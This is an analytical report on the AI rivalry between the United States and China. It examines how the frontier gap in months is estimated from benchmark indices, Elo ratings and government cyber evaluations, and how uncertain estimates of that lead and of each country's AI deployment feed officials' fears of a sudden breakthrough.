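# How uncertainty about who leads in AI shapes American and Chinese fears of a sudden breakthrough

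## The United States, China and two kinds of lead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the main areas of rivalry between the United States and China. American companies build the most capable models, Chinese companies follow some months behind at lower cost, and officials in both countries describe the outcome as a matter of national power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls it "fundamentally a two-country race". There is much less agreement about how far ahead the leader is, and in what. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but not the ones they keep back, and different tests give conflicting results. American officials and company heads still cite the size of the lead when they argue about chip exports, safety rules and the speed of development, so an error in the estimate can affect policy.

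### Who builds the strongest models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models.

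Those few companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI close behind. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on every company's models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 59, also ranked above Kimi (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The frontier gap is the distance between the best American and the best Chinese models, usually given in months. Most recent estimates put it at around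 half a year.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China. Some of the Chinese developers are conglomerates with plenty of other income: Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Others are start-ups, chiefly DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The start-ups lose money and have to keep releasing new models to attract investors, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. With so many labs, the next strong Chinese model may come from a company that few foreigners are watching, as was the case with DeepSeek until January 2025.

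Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies keep theirs private and sell access. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), former White House official R. David Edelman compared closed models to eating at a restaurant and open ones to getting the recipe. He added that some American firms privately admit to running Chinese models because these cost about 5% as much.

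### A lead in models and a lead in use

Cheap models that anyone can run do little to help a country top a ranking, but they help a great deal in getting AI into its offices, hospitals and factories. Deployment scale is the amount of AI in use in a country's economy, government and armed forces. A country can lead in it while trailing at the frontier.

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, while the United States, the second-largest market, installed about 38,500. 李 (2026), in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, reported both figures for the state news agency Xinhua from the International Federation of Robotics' annual count. China therefore installed roughly nine times as many factory robots as the United States, even though its best AI model trails the best American one by 18 index points. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and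 involve little AI, so the count is a rough guide to AI deployment, but it does show how many machines China already has that better software could run.

Other counts favor the United States. Microsoft estimated that a larger share of working-age adults use AI tools in the United States than in China, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Chinese official statistics, however, put generative AI use in China at over half the population. Which country leads depends on the measure, even more in deployment than at the frontier.

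The distinction matters because the two governments have different strategies. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and the Chinese strategy as a bet on adoption, low-cost models, exports of Chinese technology, and AI in physical machines. Edelman, who thinks power lies in the spread of the technology, said on the Brookings podcast, "While we are looking for benchmarks, they are wiring the factory floor." Edelman's example was 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States rolled it out widely, but American security officials were still dismayed at relying on foreign hardware.

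### Why a few months might matter

The American bet rests heavily on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, describes AGI as systems that can do basically anything humans can, at least in cognitive work. Edelman doubted that anyone will be able to date its arrival, and some form of AGI arguably exists already. If he is right, two governments could pass the supposed finish line of the race without agreeing that they had done so.

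A sudden breakthrough is an advance that changes the rivals' relative positions faster than the other side can detect it or respond. A fast advance does not count if the rival can see it coming or copy it before it does harm.

The most famous shock in this rivalry probably wasn't a sudden breakthrough. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones and put its training cost at just $6 million. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most laboratories use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Yet almost two years later the best Chinese models were still about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Investors' beliefs about the gap had changed far more than the gap itself.

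Anthropic's Mythos, a model from earlier in 2026, comes closer. It could find software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and JPMorganChase warned that such an ability "could widen capability asymmetries overnight". China was likely to have an equivalent model within months. Whether those months matter much depends on how quickly a government can turn a capability into power.

A small calculation makes the dependence plain. Say the trailing country reaches each capability G months after the leader. The leader then needs L months to put the capability to real use, and the follower needs F months. The follower gets there first whenever G + F is less than L. Take a gap of seven months, and a follower who is 10% quicker at putting new technology to use:

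| Time the leader needs | Time the follower needs | Who has the capability in use first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months | The leader, by 6.9 months |
| 120 months | 108 months | The follower, by 5 months |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. When conversion is quick, as it may be for finding flaws in a rival's computer systems, only one side has the weapon for nearly the whole seven-month frontier gap. A modest edge in deployment matters more than that gap when conversion takes a decade, as it may for rebuilding an economy around AI.

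Officials who worry most about the frontier gap tend to assume, often without saying so, that a lead can quickly be put to use. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). His conclusion follows if the lead can be used within those months, or if it compounds, for instance because the leading model speeds up research on the next one.

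Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organization RAND, argues that even if there is a threshold beyond which AI becomes hugely valuable, crossing it will start a stream of benefits that builds up over years. Using an image from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Jackson compares this to a marathon of adoption that begins at the threshold, rather than a sprint that ends there, with accidents and misuse slowing the runners. Jackson also borrows a division of the competition into five races. The first is the race to AGI, and a country could lose it and still do well in the other four, which concern adoption in the economy, dominance of the world market in AI, military and intelligence use, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.

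Jackson's case is strongest for the economy and weaker for cyberattack, where a government might need little more than the model and a list of targets. Nobody knows how much of AI's power will be usable so quickly, so a careful official can't dismiss a six-month lead or be sure that it is worth much.

### Three things a state may not know

Besides doubt about the lead itself, there is doubt about its value. That doubt has three parts, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

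*Where the rival is now.* In October 2026, two analyses made within about three weeks of each other reached opposite conclusions. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, a record low, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Then Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index with harder ones, most of them with questions or answers that model developers can't see in advance. This widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one, which is Chinese, from 3 points to 12. Harder and more private tests are probably the better guide to real ability, but they still cover only the models that companies let outsiders use. When asked on the Brookings podcast how big the American lead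 was, Edelman said it depends on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months."

The size of a lead depends on how fast the rival is moving, and a gap of six months today may be three or twelve months a year from now. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model of the time by early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". By late November, Z.ai's next flagship model was behind schedule. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed insiders in The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say*. In the meantime, an American rule that took effect on November 19 had restricted Chinese companies' use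 of advanced American chips in overseas data centers, and American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The rival's speed also depends on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if their makers could not follow the Americans so closely. The article compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. If that is right, the measured gap shows how well they follow, but is a poor guide to how fast they would progress alone.

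Outsiders can't be sure whether China is trying to reach AGI at all. On the Brookings podcast, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it in manufacturing, health care and government, but for the most part do not make AGI their overriding goal. Some Chinese founders do talk about AGI, and outsiders can't tell the aim from the equipment, since the same data center can run hospital software or support an attempt at AGI. The difference matters greatly to American planners because a rival six months behind that mainly wants better factories is an economic competitor, while one with the same models and a secret AGI program might achieve a sudden breakthrough.

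### From estimate to fear to action

Governments act without waiting for better numbers, so these doubts affect policy. One example is the American debate over pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian rivals, above all the Chinese Communist Party. On that view, a country can slow down only as far as its lead allows, so it needs to know how large the lead is. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that Qian asked around Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer.

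Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks the figure is missing because of fear. Evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China behind, yet Americans still worry that it is catching up or about to win. They suspect that the benchmarks miss something, or that China has a secret advantage that will soon speed it up. They also count other strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and many people take this as a sign that it will pull ahead, although Qian says a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding Chinese laboratories back. People similarly let a lead in deployment affect their judgments about who leads at the frontier.

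Estimates of the lead have a wide margin of error, and an official who fears being overtaken and hears "three to eighteen months" will plan for three. Possible responses range from trimming safety tests and refusing to slow down to sabotaging or attacking the rival's program. Chinese officials can reason the same way from behind, since they can't see what American laboratories have built but not released. Each side's actions also affect the next estimate. American chip controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now, but, as Chan pointed out on the Brookings podcast, they also push China to build its own chip industry, which makes its speed in later years harder to predict.

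There is a serious objection to the first link. Edelman suspects that in the United States, talk of a race is largely "a rationalization of policy", which officials offer after deciding what they want, and that the idea has deeper roots in China's politics. Some public statements fit this view. In clips that Brookings played on the podcast, one member of the American cabinet said that China was "trailing substantially" and another said that the United States could not afford to lose the race to it. If Edelman is right, a more accurate estimate of who leads would change what officials say more than what they decide.

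## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

Officials cite the American lead in months, but no test measures it in months. Testers start with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They combine each model's scores into one number, then look up when the leading country first had a model with that number. Both steps leave room for choice, and for one Chinese model released in July 2026, different choices gave estimates of the lead from five weeks to eleven months.

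### Combining many tests into one score

Averaging each model's scores works badly because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them, so a company could raise its model's average by leaving out the hard ones. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring exams. The chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the method estimates both at once.

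The ECI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the questions, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each model has one unknown, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point. In the standard form of the method, the expected score is

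score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The score approaches 100% when capability is far above difficulty and zero when it is far below. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The fit rates a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. It needs only the scores that exist, so models don't have to be tested on every benchmark.

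The units on Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch found that the best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year, in a nearly straight line, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. One point therefore equals about 26 days of progress at the recent pace and two months at the old one. The same gap in points can mean a long or a short delay, depending on how fast the leaders were improving when they passed that level.

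Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI estimates it by randomly resampling its benchmark results 500 times, so that some results repeat and others drop out, and refitting its statistical model each time. The middle 90% of the resulting scores form the confidence interval. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of July 2026, scored 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That five-point range equals more than four months of progress at the frontier. The error in the difference between two models is probably smaller, because resampling tends to move the scores of similar models in the same direction. But the interval reflects only which results Epoch happened to have, so it would be just as narrow if the benchmarks tested the wrong skills.

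### From a score to a date

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the trailing side has now. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

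The 14-month gap comes from the beginning of that period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Other American companies were also slow to catch up. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The upper end of the range reflects one exceptional model, so it is a poor guide to the gap in an ordinary year.

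A newer estimate from Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which at the frontier is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. This figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the random redraws. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. Open models scored 8 points lower on average over the same period, or almost seven months behind at 14 points a year.

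The treatment of ties affects the measured gap because the frontier moves in steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.2 on the ECI. Epoch's day-by-day rule counts scores within one point as tied, which includes GPT-5, at 150.0, but excludes GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3, by 0.05 points. Under this rule, DeepSeek was 6.5 months behind. Without the one-point allowance, it would have been 8.5 months behind. With the allowance, it would have been 5.2 months behind if GPT-5 Pro had scored 0.05 points lower.

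The day of the measurement matters as well. The same rule, applied to the scores that Epoch AI had on September 1, 2026, gives this:

| Day | Best Chinese model and its ECI | Day the American frontier moved past that level | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 15, 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | December 11, 2025 | 7.1 months |
| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | March 5, 2026 | 4.4 months |
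| September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | March 5, 2026 | 5.9 months |

The gap fell by almost three months overnight when Moonshot released Kimi K3, then grew by a day every day because no Chinese model that Epoch had scored did better. People tend to ask how far behind China is just after a strong Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. For example, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on July 17.

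Analysts usually smooth out such jumps by fitting one trend line to the record-setting American scores and another to the Chinese ones, then measuring the horizontal distance between them. scaling01 prefers this to comparing neighboring models because it doesn't depend on the exact dates of two or three releases and it shows whether the gap is growing. But a fitted line hides real breaks in the trend. scaling01 counts one or two such breaks in about five years: the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and, more arguably, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when AI agents took off.

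### Kimi K3, from five weeks to eleven months

Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios reported that it also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the front-end coding tests of Arena, a company that ranks models. Until then, American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that American models were six to twelve months ahead.

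The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis seemed to confirm the shock. Kimi K3 landed above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Its backward-looking gap was therefore between 37 and 49 days, or 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI its neighbors were much older. It scored above GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5, which made the gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 calculated both ranges, and the trend-line versions too:

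| Scale and direction | Neighboring models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, backward-looking | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI, backward-looking | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forward-looking, to match Mythos Preview | none possible | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

The trend lines give longer gaps because Kimi K3 did better than earlier Chinese models suggested it would, and a line fitted to all of them reflects only part of that jump. If Moonshot is really improving faster now, comparing K3 with neighboring models gives the better estimate.

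Much of the disagreement between the two scales comes from what they test. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index is agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Moonshot's strengths. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, 24 covered agents or images, and none covered cyberattack, biology or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability, which seems fair. A single gap in months averages over these differences, since a model can be five weeks behind at building web pages and more than half a year behind at research mathematics.

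Epoch had not scored every benchmark when the argument began, so scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI in two ways. Converting from the Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3, and a calculation from the first few benchmark results gave 155.5. Epoch's figure in September was 157.3. The error bars of the three estimates overlap, and the neighboring models stayed the same in Epoch's September scores, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months held. But the error bars cover more time than that range. Epoch's trend line for the frontier passed 157.3 about five months before Kimi K3 came out, the bottom of Kimi K3's interval about seven months before, and the top about three months before.

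The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the trailing side will need to reach the leader's present capability, so it depends on how fast the trailing side will improve. The target here was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had published its score only on the company's own version of the index, so scaling01 converted that score to an ECI of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Moonshot's own trend line is steeper and reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, 8.6 months after the launch.

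The forecast counts eleven months from the launch of Mythos, so in mid-July it implied that China still needed just under eight. Eleven months is how long Americans alone would have the capability, which matters to a government afraid of what its rival might do in the meantime.

A forward-looking gap is larger than a backward-looking one when the leader is accelerating or the follower improves more slowly. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year, counting Mythos, and Moonshot gains 13.8. At those rates, Moonshot would need 22 months to make the gains Anthropic makes in 12. Such forecasts quickly become outdated. scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis index to project that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if nothing changed. In August, the best Chinese models scored 60 on that index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity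 Gains*. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests, American companies released stronger models, and by late November the gap was 18 points. Tom's Hardware now thinks the American lead could grow to nine months.

### Why 3% is not a small gap

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported near-parity between American and Chinese models. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with a rating of 1,503, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

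These ratings use the Elo system, which chess players know. Models meet in pairs, people pick the better answer, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each model wins. Here the difference is 39 points:

chance that the American model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model wins about 56% of comparisons, a modest but real edge. The 2.7% gap in ratings means nothing by itself, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often the American model wins. Pairwise votes also make good models look alike, since most people can't tell two good answers to an easy question apart.

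The record-low 3% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported on LiveBench has a similar problem. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 81.1, The Business Times reported in October 2026. DeepSeek's model therefore lost 18.9 points to Anthropic's 16.6, or 14% more. The trend is somewhat better evidence than the size of the gap, since the gap on the same leaderboard was 9% in May. But scores bunch together near the top of any test, and DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, with only three Chinese models in the top 15.

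On the ECI, a gap of about 3% corresponded to a lag of more than four months, though the percentage alone might look like near-parity. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which is 3.2% below Claude Fable 5's 162.5.

### What the American government measured

The American government's testers found a much larger gap than the percentages suggest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

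CAISI also uses item response theory, but without the slope and on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five fields: cyberattack and defense, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, also plus or minus 28. A gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

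Five of CAISI's nine benchmarks show where the lead came from:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Held back by CAISI | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |

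DeepSeek nearly tied on tests with public questions and fell far behind on the others. The difference probably reflects how hard the tests were as well as tuning, meaning training aimed at particular tests. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, and DeepSeek also did poorly on CAISI's cyber benchmark, with 32% against 71%, although CAISI built it from exercises on an existing university training platform.

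CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which guards against picking tests that favor the American side. Its estimate also agrees with the 6.5 to 8.5 months that the ECI gives for the same model. The estimate is less certain as a figure for China as a whole. DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored almost two points higher on the ECI. By Epoch's rule, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind.

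The next government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only the model's ability to attack computer systems. The American center and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain once in ten attempts.

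That evaluation gave no lag in months, and its overall score for Kimi K3 has a wide error bar because it rests on the 41 flaws alone. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Later in 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber-only version of the ECI. Tom's Hardware repeated Barry's figure as a gap "in intelligence", without saying that it covered only cyber.

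METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of human work. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted curves to METR's data and estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's, which is based on a quite different measure.

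### What released models cannot show

All these figures count from the day outsiders could first use a model. A company may have had it for weeks or months by then, and the two countries' companies don't wait equally long. The correction is simple to write down:

real gap = measured gap + American delay − Chinese delay

Mythos gives a rough idea of how long American models are used internally before the public gets them. Anthropic's staff could use a version from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the launch. Fable 5, a public model with about the same ECI, came out on June 9, fifteen weeks after that version. For the Chinese delay there is only a guess from a forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, which suggests that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If these cases are typical, delays add between one and three months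 to the measured gap. The post suggests a larger effect, putting the gap at under two months by release dates and at about six once Mythos is counted, but most of that increase comes from comparing Kimi with a much stronger American model.

In July scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished their next models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, but were holding them back because they were unsure of the law on releasing models with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities. Fable 5.1 joined the public rankings in the autumn, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Chinese companies also hold back releases. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights over cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but testers could still score the model, so the delay hardly affects the measured gap.

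Release timing also affects the measured gap, as the sawtooth pattern of July 2026 showed. A gap measured on the day of a Chinese release is likely to be one or two months shorter than one measured six weeks later. This error can make the gap look too short or too long, and averaging over many days, as Epoch does, removes most of it.

Tuning to benchmarks has a larger effect, and it favors China. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, a difference of about four months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimate of the gap may be too small. American companies tune as well, so only the difference in tuning between the two sides distorts the gap. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the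 practice as standard across much of the industry and reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Since the ECI mixes public and private tests, its gap probably needs a correction of between zero and four months. Training on the outputs of stronger models could inflate scores in a similar way, if it transfers an American model's answers better than that model's general ability.

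scaling01 points to one sign that nobody can tune for. By July 2026 no Chinese model had produced a scientific breakthrough, such as solving an open problem in mathematics.

Secret projects are the hardest to allow for. A hidden Chinese program would make the true gap smaller than the measured one, and a hidden American program would make it larger. If a Chinese laboratory had privately matched Claude Fable 5 on the day Kimi K3 came out, the backward-looking gap would have been five weeks instead of four or five months, but every published score would be the same. Commercial pressure to release makes this less likely for the start-ups. It doesn't rule out a state program, though such a program would need many advanced chips.

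| Source of error | Effect on Kimi K3's ECI gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months |
|---|---|
| American companies hold models back longer | Adds 1 to 3 months |
| Chinese companies tune more to public tests | Adds 0 to 4 months |
| Measurement on the day of a Chinese release | Adds 1 to 2 months for a typical day |
| Secret Chinese project | Subtracts an unknown amount, possibly the whole gap |
| Secret American project | Adds an unknown amount |

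These are rough estimates from a handful of cases, and they are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Leaving out measurement timing and secret projects, they put the real gap in July 2026 between five and twelve months. The likelier part of that range is six to nine months, which includes CAISI's estimate of eight months for an earlier model. Nearly all the errors with a known direction make the American lead look shorter than it is. The only error that could erase the lead is missing a secret Chinese project, which better benchmarks would not reveal.

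## Comparing how widely each country uses AI

The frontier gap compares the quality of each side's best model, while deployment scale covers several measures. A country can have more people using AI, more firms relying on it in production, more text passing through its models, more computing power to serve users, more industrial robots, or more AI in its armed forces. Even on a single measure, which country leads can depend on who did the counting.

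### People who use AI

By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China, just over half the population, were using generative AI (AI that produces text and images). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) took this figure from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. Microsoft estimated that 16.4% of people in China aged 15 to 64 used AI in the first quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). That would be about 160 million people, less than a quarter of the official count.

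Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts American AI use at 31.3%, which ranks 21st in the world. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026) reports that the figure rose to 33.0% in the second quarter. China's official figure is 17 points higher than that, but the United States leads by 15 points when Microsoft's first-quarter numbers are used for both countries.

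Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the usage records its software sends back, mostly from Windows computers and products such as Bing and Copilot. It adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. A single visit to one of 19 AI tools counts as much as daily use, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* (2026). In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind the estimate, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that relying on Microsoft's data alone may bias the results. The problem is worst in countries like China, where Microsoft lacks consolidated data. Someone in China who uses a Chinese chatbot on a phone is counted only through the adjustments.

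Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. That is almost a third of the users Microsoft's estimate implies for the whole country over a whole quarter, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu were promoting rival chatbots at the same time. The comparison is rough because the companies used holiday giveaways to attract people, many of whom may not have stayed.

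The official count is probably closer to the number of people who have tried AI, and it is a poor guide to how much work AI does. Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. The news reports give no minimum amount of use, so a person who asked one question may count the same as an office worker who uses AI all day. An American count on the same terms would probably also be well above 33%.

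### Firms that use it in production

Surveys of firms disagree too, and the ones that cover both countries are old. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from another Washington think tank, sets two of them side by side:

| Survey and question | United States or North America | China or Greater China |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organization uses generative AI | 65% | 83% |
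| McKinsey, March 2025: uses AI for work, in total | 57% | 56% |
| McKinsey: for work only | 15% | 25% |
| McKinsey: for work and privately | 42% | 31% |

The 18-point Chinese lead in the SAS survey comes from its broadest question about AI use. American firms were slightly ahead on full implementation, so many of the Chinese firms that reported using AI were probably running trials. McKinsey found the two countries tied. CSIS describes McKinsey's totals as shares of organizations, but the breakdown covers respondents' own use of AI. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to help with emails has adopted AI far less than one that runs its production line with AI.

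Company claims are more vivid and harder to check. Yueda Textile says that labor productivity at a plant in Jiangsu province more than quadrupled and processing costs fell by 26% after an "AI-driven transformation," according to Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026). The plant also has new automated vehicles and digital machinery, and the article doesn't separate their effect from that of AI. Xinhua is also a state news agency that chose the plant as a success story. American evidence often comes from companies that sell AI. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, reports that AI agents were involved in 2.3 million proposed code changes on its GitHub platform in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025. Programmers all over the world use GitHub, so we can learn little about AI use in the United States even from an accurate count.

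### Tokens and computing power

Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Chinese officials measure AI adoption by token use. Daily use in China passed 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). It was 140 trillion in March and just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025, according to *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026). Token use grew about 500-fold in a year and a half, while the number of users grew less than threefold, from about 250 million to 700 million.

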